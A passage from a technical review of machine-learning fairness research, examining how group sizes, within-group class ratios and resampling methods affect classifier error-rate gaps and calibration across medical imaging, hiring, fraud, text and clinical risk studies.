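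The formula also assumes that extra data never hurt, which is sometimes false. In the skin-lesion data, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Removing that study raised the model's AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

Borza and colleagues tested 21 group shares on Adult, from 0% to 100% at a fixed total size, using boosted decision trees. Gaps by sex, race and age persisted, and the shares had little effect except at the extremes. Bayes' rule would predict this for the true positive rate, because the researchers weighted the classes equally overall but not within each group, so the difference in base rates remained however many women they included. They attributed the gaps to some groups being harder to learn, and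 found that deeper trees and more trees usually reduced the gaps. Since the models didn't receive the protected characteristics as inputs, both base rates and learning difficulty could contribute.

The source of the extra examples also affected the classifier. Borza and colleagues could raise a group's share of intensive-care records by sampling at random from all patients or by choosing hospitals where the group was common. When they chose hospitals, raising the share of one ethnic group or one gender above its share of the test data made predictions worse for everyone. Choosing hospitals also changes which kinds of patients the data contains, so the two methods can produce the same group shares but different classifiers.

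### Eleven shares in four datasets

Alloula and colleagues studied group shares on a larger scale, using datasets of coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They trained a network on a random part of each dataset, then continued training it on 11 sets of the same total size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. For each pair of groups, they fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy against its own share and averaged the two slopes.

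The slopes on the three real datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that going from none of a group's data to nothing but its data raises its balanced accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The table gives a selection for networks in which all the parameters could change, with both slopes multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | Groups | Slope of balanced accuracy | Slope of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
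| Chest X-rays | Women, men | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Under 60, over 60 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable, fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Side view, front view | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Skin lesions | Men, women | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Skin lesions | Two sets of image sources | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| Comments | Gender mentioned or not | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 | 8.9 |

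For random splits, where the true slope should be zero, the slopes of balanced accuracy were between −1.0 and 0.8. The slope for sex on chest X-rays is therefore no larger than noise, but the slope for sex on skin lesions is well above it.

These slopes don't measure the effect of group size alone, because the groups kept their different base rates. In the X-ray data, 35% of images from portable scanners and 11% from fixed ones showed the condition, so changing each group's share of the training data also changed the overall share of positives. This can shift a classifier's scores relative to its cutoff. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, and its slopes are often only about half as steep, so the change in the overall share of positives may account for part of the effect on balanced accuracy.

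When only the final layer was trained, accuracy depended much less on each group's share of the training data. In that setting, the loss also changed about twice as steeply with shares below 10% and above 90% as it did over the whole range. Having at least some examples from a group therefore seems to matter more than reaching exactly half.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for the differences: that a group benefits most from a larger share if it was scarce in the initial training data, if the initial network did badly on it, or if its classes were unequal in size. None was reliable across the three real datasets. Scarcity had no significant correlation with the benefit in any of them, and none of the explanations worked on the skin lesions. Poor initial performance did predict a larger benefit on the X-rays (a correlation of 0.52) and on the comments (0.93), and class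 imbalance had a correlation of magnitude 0.95 with the benefit on the comments.

### The latent separation hypothesis

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, which the final layer uses to make the prediction. According to the latent separation hypothesis, the network's accuracy on a group depends on that group's share of the training data to the extent that the network represents the groups differently. If women and men with the same disease have similar representations, what the final layer learns from men also applies to women.

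Alloula and colleagues trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones in images coloured red or green. Accuracy on red images hardly depended on their share of the training data, but accuracy on digits below 5 fell sharply as their share fell. The network can ignore colour, but learning the shapes of 6 and 7 does little to help it classify 2 and 3. Each group was always half even and half odd. As on CIFAR-4, equal class ratios did not make up for a shortage of one group's examples.

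They also proved a limit on how much the shares can matter. Let Z be the representation, and let ε be the largest total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z within either class. The theorem compares two classifiers that use the same fixed Z but learn from data with different group shares. The change in any group's balanced accuracy is at most

2ε + (the change in overall balanced accuracy).

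The result holds because, for any classifier that uses only Z, a group's true positive and true negative rates are each within ε of the overall rates. The group's balanced accuracy is therefore within ε of the overall balanced accuracy under each classifier, so the two classifiers together contribute at most 2ε.

Within-group class balance gives equalised odds when the original features meet a certain condition. A small ε means that the network's representation, Z, approximately meets the same condition. If Z meets it exactly, every classifier that uses only Z satisfies equalised odds, so a developer needn't equalise the groups' sizes to get equal error rates.

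The theorem assumes a fixed representation and a fixed test population. It gives only an upper limit on how much a group's accuracy can change, so a large ε doesn't prove that shares matter. Even an ε of 0.05 allows a change of 10 percentage points, which is more than most of the measured slopes.

The measured distances also can't safely be used in the formula. Alloula and colleagues calculated a distance for each number in the representation and averaged them, which can miss differences in how the numbers vary together. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In one group the two numbers always match, and in the other they never do. The average distance is zero, but the distance between the full distributions is 1, the maximum. Small samples inflate the estimates instead, and in the skin lesion data even random groups had distances above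 0.25.

The evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes mainly from experiments. In all three real datasets, groups with more distant representations depended more on their shares of the training data. This was also true when the researchers trained the whole network, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93. Another distance measure, which accounts for how the numbers in a representation vary together, gave similar correlations, so the problem with averaging undermines the numerical limit more than the general pattern.

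### Changing the separation, and using it to plan

Alloula and colleagues tested whether separation causes the dependence on shares. During the initial training on chest X-rays, they penalised differences between the average representations of front and side views within each class. Measured separation fell by 13%, and the average slope across five pairs of groups fell from 0.010 to zero.

This is only weak evidence of causation, because overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have removed information that the network needed for the diagnosis, and a network that learns less may depend less on its training data for that reason alone. Losing nearly 6 points of accuracy would also be hard to justify for removing a dependence of 1 point.

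Measuring separation is more useful for deciding what data to collect. Alloula and colleagues measured it in two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which they describe as vision-language models. Each had already been trained on over a million images. Before any further training, the models' representations differed most between scanner types and between views, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers then trained a new final layer on 16,000 X-rays, varying each group's share. Balancing the views or scanner types raised the groups' average accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing gender or race had little effect.

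A developer with a limited budget could therefore prioritise a range of scanners and views. But these results only measure how much each group's accuracy changes with its share of the training data. They don't show whether the groups end up equally accurate, because a group's accuracy can stay the same at every share and still be lower than another group's.

Demographic balance sometimes helps. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of fake videos trained on two sets of 1,104 videos each, one demographically balanced and the other 65.3% male. Detectors trained on the balanced set were more accurate and had smaller disparities between groups. Both sets had the same ratio of real to fake videos, the same number of people and the same mix of video generators. This makes the comparison better evidence for the effect of demographic composition than one in which the ratio of real to fake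 also changes. The size of the benefit is less certain, because one detector's fairness measures had standard deviations of 3 to 5 percentage points when the researchers resampled the data.

### When more images of women did not help women

Medical imaging offers some of the clearest tests of how group shares affect a classifier, because researchers can train on images of women alone, men alone or a mixture. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) found a strong link between each sex's share of the training images and the gap in performance between the sexes. But some gaps remained even when a model was trained only on images of the disadvantaged sex.

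Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) investigated these remaining gaps in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They trained networks on two chest X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert, using sets of constant size with 0%, 50% or 100% women. Each patient contributed one image, and half of the test patients were women. They repeated the process with ten random splits and compared six diseases that appear in both collections.

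For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the network trained on NIH had a higher AUC for men at every mix, even when trained only on women. On CheXpert, it did better on women at every mix. A gap caused by a fixed biological difference between the sexes should not reverse between hospitals. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, to test whether the cause was breast tissue obscuring part of the lungs, didn't close the gap. Networks trained on either collection had large gaps only when tested on NIH, so the cause is probably something in the NIH data, such as labelling errors or differences between the patients.

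Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, found cases where a group did better when the training data included none of its own examples. Their networks outlined organs on abdominal CT scans, a different task from classification. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines divided by their combined size. For each of two collections of scans, they trained one network on women and another on the same number of men.

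In the AMOS collection, the network trained only on men outlined women's left kidneys 1.25% better than the network trained only on women. In another collection, TotalSegmentator, performance on men's kidneys fell by about 6% when the network was trained only on women. Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the training scans matters more than sex itself. The standard deviation of left-kidney volume in TotalSegmentator was 80 ml among men and 69 ml among women, so the men's scans may have covered a wider range of shapes. This explanation fits the direction of both results, but the evidence is a correlation across a few organs and two collections.

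*Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024) is the study most relevant to the hypothesis. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions, using training sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each sex always had as many malignant images as benign ones, so the classes were balanced within each group even when the group sizes differed, which is the same kind of balance that Fair Oversampling produces.

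Their standard network had a higher AUC for men when women supplied 0% or 25% of the images, showed no significant difference at 50% or 75%, and had a higher AUC for women only at 100%. In the two 3-to-1 mixes, the network did worse on women with 1,470 images of women and 4,412 of men, but not significantly worse on men with 1,618 images of men and 4,852 of women. A similar number of images from the smaller group was enough for men but not for women, although the total size also differed somewhat between the mixes.

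*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports a similar experiment with an additional mix of 95% women and 5% men. The standard network still performed equally well on both sexes. When classes are balanced within each group, a classifier can therefore perform equally well on both groups despite a large imbalance in group sizes in one direction, but unequally with a smaller imbalance in the other.

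Most of these classification studies measured only the AUC, which can be equal across groups while error rates differ. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), none of 117 existing chest X-ray models had a significant difference in AUC between the sexes on the MIMIC-CXR collection, but 93 had a significant difference in false positive rate. A classifier trained on a given mix of women and men can therefore have equal AUCs for both sexes without satisfying equalised odds.

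## Experiments that vary counts and ratios separately

An experiment can separate the effect of equal counts from that of equal ratios only if it changes one and holds the other fixed. Fair Oversampling changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the two effects. A few other studies come closer to doing so, in hiring, fraud detection, income prediction and text classification.

### Selection rates and group sizes in hiring

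*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) used records of 2,501 applicants to one US employer. The models predicted whether the employer had advanced an applicant to the next stage. The employer had advanced 60% of White applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants.

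The fairness measure was the adverse impact ratio, which is a minority group's selection rate divided by the White selection rate. It is a version of demographic parity, not equalised odds. Under a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The employer's own decisions had ratios of 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

Hickman and colleagues changed these ratios in the training data to values from 0.6 to 1.4, where 1 is ratio balance, mostly by adding copies or synthetic versions of successful Black and Hispanic applicants. In half of the runs with altered data, they also made the three groups equal in size. They crossed these conditions with 11 learning algorithms and 14 sets of features from questionnaires and interview transcripts, training 9,702 models. In the main analysis, every model selected the top-scoring half of the test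 applicants, so no model could look fairer just by selecting more people.

The table shows the average ratio of non-White to White selection rates on the test data:

| Features | Untreated | Ratio balance | Ratio balance and equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.771 |
| Interview transcripts | 0.844 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Balancing the ratios helped slightly, and equalising group sizes added almost nothing. Setting the training ratio to 1.4, which favours minority applicants, raised the averages to 0.854 and 0.891. Average accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.4% with questionnaires and from 62.5% to 61.1% with transcripts.

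The test of group sizes is weaker than it looks, because adding successful minority applicants also enlarges their groups. The data contained only four more rejected Black applicants than rejected White ones, so equalising the two groups' pass rates also made them nearly the same size. The results for Hispanic applicants are more informative. Equalising their pass rate would bring them to about 750 people, against about 915 White applicants, so equalising group sizes as well did change their share. Their selection ratio hardly changed, going from 0.772 to 0.770 with questionnaires and from 0.793 to 0.797 with transcripts.

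Balancing the ratios had only a small effect. For the most accurate type of model, it raised the Black-to-White ratio from 0.715 to 0.747 and the Hispanic-to-White ratio from 0.611 to 0.649, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in every group would be about as accurate, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.83. The model's error rates therefore probably still favoured White applicants after balancing. This would happen if equally successful applicants from different groups differed in their features.

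### The best mix of fraud records

In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) searched for the best proportions instead of assuming that equal ones were best. Their main dataset has a million artificial bank records modelled on real ones. Only 1.1% are fraudulent, and 4.3% belong to customers aged 50 or over. The fraud rate is 3.5% among these older customers and 1.0% among younger ones.

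The search used three settings, each running from 0 (the original data) to 1 (equality). One controlled the relative size of the groups, one the relative size of the classes, and one how similar the groups' shares of honest customers were. These match the three basic conditions of equal group totals, equal class totals and equal ratios, so setting all three to 1 gives full count balance. For each learning method, Yalcin and colleagues looked for the settings that minimised the sum of two losses. The first measured how far the ratio between the model's flagging rates for older and younger customers was from 1. The second measured how far the correlation between the model's predictions and the true classes was from 1.

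No method did best at full equality. Converting the reported settings into proportions gives:

| Learning method | Older customers' share of the data | Fraud share | Fraud rate, older | Fraud rate, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 4% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Logistic regression | 29% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 19% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Support vector machine | 20% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
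| Learned fair representation | 11% | 45.1% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| Random forest | 6% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Full count balance | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The two groups' fraud rates ended up close together in every row, although the groups stayed far from equal in size and the best fraud share ranged from the original 1.1% to 50%. Some of this apparent evidence for ratios over counts comes from the formula. The third setting acts on the shares of honest customers, which start at 96.5% and 99.0%. These are so similar that making fraud common brings the two fraud rates together almost automatically. Only the rows where fraud stayed rare, logistic regression and naive Bayes, provide much evidence about ratios.

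The best proportions found by the search are also unstable. Each test set in the search had about 1,000 records, which at the original rates would include about 11 frauds, one or two of them by older customers. For logistic regression, the best share of older customers was 45% in a coarse search and 29% in a finer one. On a larger test set, the ratio of flagging rates fell from 0.99 to 0.51 for logistic regression and from 1.00 to 0.58 for the random forest. Both models therefore flagged older customers about half as often as younger ones, although older customers commit fraud more often. The search is decent evidence against treating full equality as the default, but it doesn't establish which proportions are better.

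### Four kinds of balance on tabular data

The most direct comparison of full count balance with ratio balance is by Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*. They used Adult, German Credit, a Dutch census dataset with 60,000 records and the dataset of 30,000 credit card clients. Five generators produced synthetic records for each kind of balance, although one couldn't handle the Dutch data. They trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, without the protected characteristic as an input.

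For ratio balance, they gave the smaller group the larger group's class ratio. On Adult, this means adding high-earning women until women have the same base rate as men, 30.4%. The table shows the sum of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rate on real test data, averaged here over the generators:

| Dataset and groups | Untreated | Group-total balance | Ratio balance | Within-group class balance | Full count balance |
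|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Adult, race | 0.092 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Adult, sex and race combined | 0.205 | 0.238 | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.088 | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.092 | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| Credit card clients, sex | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.040 |

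Ratio balance gave the smallest gaps on Adult for all three ways of forming groups. With groups defined by sex, making all four cells equal left the classifier slightly less fair than no treatment. On the other datasets the differences were small, and no kind of balance clearly improved on the original data. The last two columns differ only in whether the groups are also equal in size, and that difference changed the sum of the gaps by less than 0.01 in every row. This agrees with the FairBalance results.

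Panagiotou and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratio balance to the fact that it needs less synthetic data. On the whole Adult dataset, ratio balance would take about 4,500 synthetic records and full count balance about 42,000. Synthetic records would then make up nearly half of the training set under count balance, where unrealistic ones can do more damage. The choice of generator also mattered. Under ratio balance by sex on Adult, the sum of the gaps ranged from 0.079 with a neural network to 0.137 with a method based on decision trees. Repeating the experiment with reweighted real records instead of synthetic ones would show how much of the advantage remains.

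### Two sampling methods with the same ratios

Popoola and Sheppard (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Performance–Fairness Tradeoff via Protected-Category Sampling*, compared "oversampling" with "proportional sampling". Oversampling copies records until every group is as large as the largest. Proportional sampling draws the same fixed number of records, such as 5,000, from every group. Both produce group-total balance, and apart from chance variation neither changes a group's base rate. The methods therefore differ mainly in the amount of data, and comparing them doesn't test counts against ratios, despite their names.

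The groups were combinations of age and sex, and also race on Adult and COMPAS. The classifier was a shallow decision tree. On Adult, the equalised-odds gap was 0.36 without sampling, 0.66 with oversampling and 0.46 with proportional sampling. On German Credit, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.37 with oversampling and 0.32 with proportional sampling. On COMPAS, it fell from 0.39 to 0.26 with either method.

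Two other methods in the study did change the ratios. They added synthetic records to the smaller groups and labelled a fixed share of those records positive, 34% on Adult. At that share, a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 10% would have a base rate of 31.6% once synthetic records brought it to 10,000. These methods reduced the gap to 0.25 and 0.28 on Adult and to 0.15 and 0.13 on German Credit, but they did slightly worse than copying on COMPAS.

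Equal ratios may not be the cause of these improvements. The methods assigned the synthetic labels at random, regardless of a record's features, so they also weakened the link between features and outcome in the smaller groups. The results are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.2 on Adult. The accuracy of about 0.90 on COMPAS may mean that a feature revealed the outcome, since Dablain and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of only about 0.67 on that dataset.

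### Equal totals with unequal ratios in tweets

A dataset of tweets provides the cleanest test of whether equal totals are enough. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones. The groups were tweets resembling African American English and tweets resembling Standard American English. Earlier researchers had built the training set of 100,000 tweets with these shares:

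| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 40% | 10% |
| Standard American English | 10% | 40% |

Each class and each group made up half of the data, and only the ratios were unequal. The fairness measure was the root mean square of two gaps between the groups, one in accuracy on happy tweets and one in accuracy on sad tweets. It is zero only under equalised odds.

Without balancing, the gap was 40.2 percentage points. Weighting the four cells equally reduced it to 14.7, and discarding tweets until the cells were equal reduced it to 15.0. Accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, partly because the test set also had equal cells, so using dialect to predict mood no longer helped there. Reweighting used the same tweets and left the class and group totals unchanged, so the improvement must have come from the ratios. Equal counts weren't sufficient to remove the gap, since about 15 points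 remained with all four cells equal. A loss function that directly penalised differences between the groups reduced the gap further, to 10.8.

*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) used the same tweets to test the effect of giving the network the author's group as an input. This input raised the gap from 31.0 to 65.2 points without balancing, but lowered it from 21.5 to 13.8 after balancing. As expected from Bayes' rule, the group stops being evidence about mood once the ratios are equal, so the input can then only help the network interpret each dialect's words.

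### Gender balance within 28 professions

Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a person's profession from a biography. The data had 257,000 biographies, 28 professions and two genders, which makes 56 cells. They equalised the gender totals, then the genders within each profession, and finally all 56 cells. The second option is ratio balance with equal group sizes, since men and women then have the same mix of professions, but common professions stay common. The gap is the root mean square over professions of the difference in true positive rate, in percentage points:

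| Balance | Route | Training examples | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Gender totals | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Gender totals | Discarding | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Genders within each profession | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Genders within each profession | Discarding | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All 56 cells | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
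| All 56 cells | Discarding | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Equalising the gender totals had almost no effect, but the totals were nearly equal to begin with. With reweighting, equalising the counts for every combination of gender and profession left a much smaller gap than balancing the genders within each profession, at similar accuracy. With discarding, balancing within each profession gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy, because equalising all the counts left only about 90 biographies per combination.

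The paper's main comparison hides this reversal because it uses discarding to balance within professions but reweighting for full count balance. Reweighting within professions was also less accurate than discarding 86% of the data, which is odd and may mean that something about the training didn't work well with the weights.

The gap measure favours full count balance because it gives rare and common professions equal weight, as does a training set with equal-sized cells. Accuracy mostly reflects the common professions, where full count balance helps least.

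### How the test set affects the measurement

A fairness measure can change because the test data changed, even if the classifier didn't. To study this, Brzezinski and colleagues drew subsets of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset. In one series, the share of women ranged from 1% to 99%, while half of each sex were high earners. In the other, the share of high earners ranged from 1% to 99%, with equal numbers of men and women in each class. Every subset in both series therefore had ratio balance. They trained six kinds of classifier on two-thirds of each subset and tested them on the rest.

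Varying women's share barely changed any of the six fairness measures, which supports the view that group sizes matter little once the ratios are equal. Varying the share of high earners had more effect. The gap in true positive rate became unstable when high earners were scarce, and the gap in false positive rate became unstable when low earners were scarce. Gaps in precision were even less stable, while gaps in accuracy and in the share labelled positive were the most stable.

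The test data always had the same proportions as the training data, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in the classifier from a change in the measurement. When 1% of a subset are high earners, the subset has 11 of them, and only about four are in the test data. If two are men and two are women, each group's true positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Scarce cells also make absolute gaps look larger. Suppose the true positive rate is exactly 0.7 in both groups, so the true gap is zero. With 20 positives per group in the test data, the measured absolute gap will still average about 12 percentage points by chance. With 500 per group, it will average about 2.

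Resampling the test data changes other measures, such as precision, however large the test set is. For logistic regression trained on fraud data with four equal cells, Yalcin and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.76, a true positive rate of 0.76 and a precision of 0.77. If 1.1% of the test records were fraudulent, as the paper's description implies, precision would be only about 0.03. The reported value fits a test set that is half fraud, so the researchers apparently resampled the test data as well. The fair-representation method in the same table has a precision of 0.02, which fits the original fraud rate, so the two results can't be compared. Testing every method on one fixed set of real records avoids this problem.

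### Comparing methods at different accuracies

Most of these studies compare methods without matching their accuracy or their rate of positive predictions, so a method can look fairer because of where its cutoff happens to fall. In the worked example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the untreated classifier was more accurate but less fair than the one trained on equal classes. The two differed only in their cutoffs, since both ranked the members of each group in the same order. If a developer chose a separate cutoff for each group to get equalised odds at the highest possible accuracy, both classifiers would be 85.2% accurate.

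A fairer way to compare methods is therefore to set group-specific cutoffs on each method's scores so that all methods have the same fairness gap, and then compare accuracy. Any remaining difference in accuracy reflects how well the scores separate positives from negatives. Hickman and colleagues came closer to this by having every model select the same share of applicants, but they used one cutoff for all groups.

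The fraud study shows how much a cutoff can matter. When Yalcin and colleagues left the fraud share at 1.1%, logistic regression flagged nobody, even with the two age groups equal in size and in fraud rate. In their later search, which also tuned the cutoff, the best training set for logistic regression still had 1.1% fraud, so the earlier failure was apparently due to too high a cutoff rather than too few fraud records.

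A single score that combines accuracy and fairness can change even when the model doesn't. Han and colleagues ranked methods by their distance from an ideal point, defined by the best achievable accuracy and the smallest achievable gap. In two of their comparisons, the same model, with the same accuracy and gap, has distances of 0.043 and 0.057 because the ideal point changed. Shen and colleagues instead tuned each method to reduce the gap while staying close to its best achievable accuracy, and noted that the field had no standard procedure for this.

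The table shows what each study compared and the effect on its own fairness measure:

| Study | Data | Balance tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman and colleagues | Job applicants | Ratio balance, with and without equal group sizes | Slightly fairer with equal ratios; equal sizes added almost nothing |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Bank fraud | Search over group sizes, class sizes and ratios | No optimum at full equality; optima unstable |
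| Panagiotou and colleagues | Adult | Four kinds of balance | Ratio balance fairest; full count balance mixed |
| Panagiotou and colleagues | German Credit, Dutch census, credit card clients | Four kinds of balance | Small differences; no clear gain over untreated data |
| Popoola and Sheppard | Adult, German Credit, COMPAS | Group-total balance with more or less data | Less fair on Adult, fairer on the other two; imprecise |
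| Shen and colleagues | Tweets | Equal cells, starting from equal class and group totals | Gap fell from 40 to 15 points |
| Han and colleagues | Biographies | Gender totals, genders within professions, all cells | Gender totals had no effect; ranking of the other two depended on the route |
| Brzezinski and colleagues | Adult | Group sizes varied with equal ratios | Almost no change, but very small test cells |

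## What balancing does to predicted probabilities and decisions

Balancing the classes within each group keeps a classifier from learning how common the outcome is in each group. This can equalise error rates, but if the groups' base rates really differ, the predicted probabilities become wrong. A developer can correct the probabilities afterwards, but if the same cutoff applies to everybody, this brings back the unequal error rates.

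### The meaning of a score after balancing

In the worked example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a model trained on balanced classes gives the same score to everyone with the same x. That score is right for group a, whose base rate really is 0.5, and too high for group b:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being positive at a score of 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| True chance of being positive at a score of 0.8 | 80% | 50% |
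| Average score | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Share labelled positive | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy before balancing | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Of every 1,000 members of group b, 200 are positive. The untreated classifier finds 124 of them and the balanced one finds 168. But the balanced classifier also flags 127 negatives, compared with 36 before, so it raises about two more false alarms for each extra positive it finds. Before balancing, the shares of the two groups labelled positive were even further apart, at 50% and 16%.

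Ratio balance at the overall base rate of 0.35 distorts the scores of both groups. A score of 0.5 then means a 65% chance of being positive in group a and 32% in group b. Equalising the classes within each sex in the Adult dataset would make a score of 0.5 mean about a 30% chance of high income for a man and about 11% for a woman, assuming the model fits well.

### Adding the base rates back

By Bayes' rule, a person's true log-odds of being positive are the log of their likelihood ratio plus ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is their group's base rate. In data with equal classes in each group, the second term is ln 1 = 0, so the model learns only the first. If s is the log-odds that the balanced model predicts, then

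corrected log-odds = s + ln(p/(1 − p)).

In the example, the correction is zero for group a and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for group b, so in group b a score of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.5. If the training data had a base rate q other than 0.5, the correction also subtracts ln(q/(1 − q)).

The corrected scores are calibrated within both groups. But with a cutoff of 0.5, members of group b now need a balanced score of at least 0.8, and so an x of at least 0.69, to be classified as positive. The untreated classifier has the same cutoff on x for group b, so its unequal true positive rates of 0.84 and 0.62 return, along with the gap in false positive rates. Keeping the error rates equal would require a cutoff of 0.5 for group a and 0.2 for group b.

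The correction requires knowing each person's group and each group's true base rate. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the base rates from unlabelled data in the population where the classifier will operate, and calibrating the original model before applying the shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the shift leaves any other error in the log-odds the same size, though the error in the probability can grow or shrink.

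The formula also assumes that balancing doesn't change the distribution of features within each cell. This holds on average for random copying, random deletion and reweighting, but not for SMOTE. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the correction for the overall base rate to gradient boosting models trained on five datasets balanced with SMOTE. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean prediction and the actual share of positives across ten bands of predictions, rose from 0.090 to 0.096 after the correction. On Adult, it rose from 0.035 to 0.082.

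Liu attributes this to interpolation changing what positives look like. More specifically, the low initial error on Adult suggests that the trees may partly separate synthetic records from real ones, for example by fractional values in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Predictions for real people would then still reflect roughly the original base rate, and subtracting a shift that isn't in them would make them too low.

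Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data, reduced the error to 0.026. It also lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because the model had less data to train on. Calibrating scores within groups would require a separate curve for each group, which is difficult to fit when a group has few positives.

### Evidence from clinical risk models

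Most evidence on this problem comes from medicine, where researchers balance the classes without regard to protected groups. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to records of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of which were malignant. They used the original data and versions balanced by random deletion, random copying or SMOTE.

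The calibration intercept is the amount that has to be added to the predicted log-odds to make the average predicted risk correct. It was about 0.05 for models trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing. The correction formula predicts −1.44 for this training set, so nearly all of the error comes from the changed base rate. The models all ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.80.

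The errors were larger for rarer outcomes. In simulations where 1% of patients had the outcome, the typical intercept after balancing was −4.5 or lower. An error of that size turns a true risk of 1% into a prediction of about 50%. Refitting the intercept on the original data removed almost all of the average error, but SMOTE also made the predictions too extreme, which a constant shift can't fix.

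*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six learning algorithms. In all 18 scenarios, models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated as those trained with it. Shifting the intercept afterwards improved calibration but often didn't fully restore it. Random forests trained on copied records were an exception, often staying well calibrated in the simulations, but they overestimated the risk of death among real intensive-care patients.

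Real datasets give similar results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. For a logistic regression predicting coronary artery disease, the Brier score rose from 0.089 to about 0.2 while the AUC stayed at 0.75 or 0.76. Only a random forest predicting low blood sugar ranked patients noticeably better after balancing. Random deletion raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but also raised its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

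One case study, *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, is more favourable. It reports that resampling raised the AUC for most algorithms but led to overestimated risks, and suggests that such models can still be useful when clinicians only need to identify patients at very low or very high risk. Researchers who propose new oversampling methods rarely check calibration. Intharah and colleagues found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies they reviewed. In their benchmark, SMOTE raised the Brier score in 470 of 636 combinations of dataset and learner.

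How much balancing worsens calibration depends on the learner and the balancing method. For the tree-based models that Liu tested, the expected calibration error was 0.052 on the original data, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with random deletion. The worst case was a dataset with 70 negatives per positive, where deletion raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 records, because a second sample of the same size did equally badly. But both samples had equal classes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the small size or the changed base rate caused the error. Testing that would require a sample of 50 records with the original class ratio.

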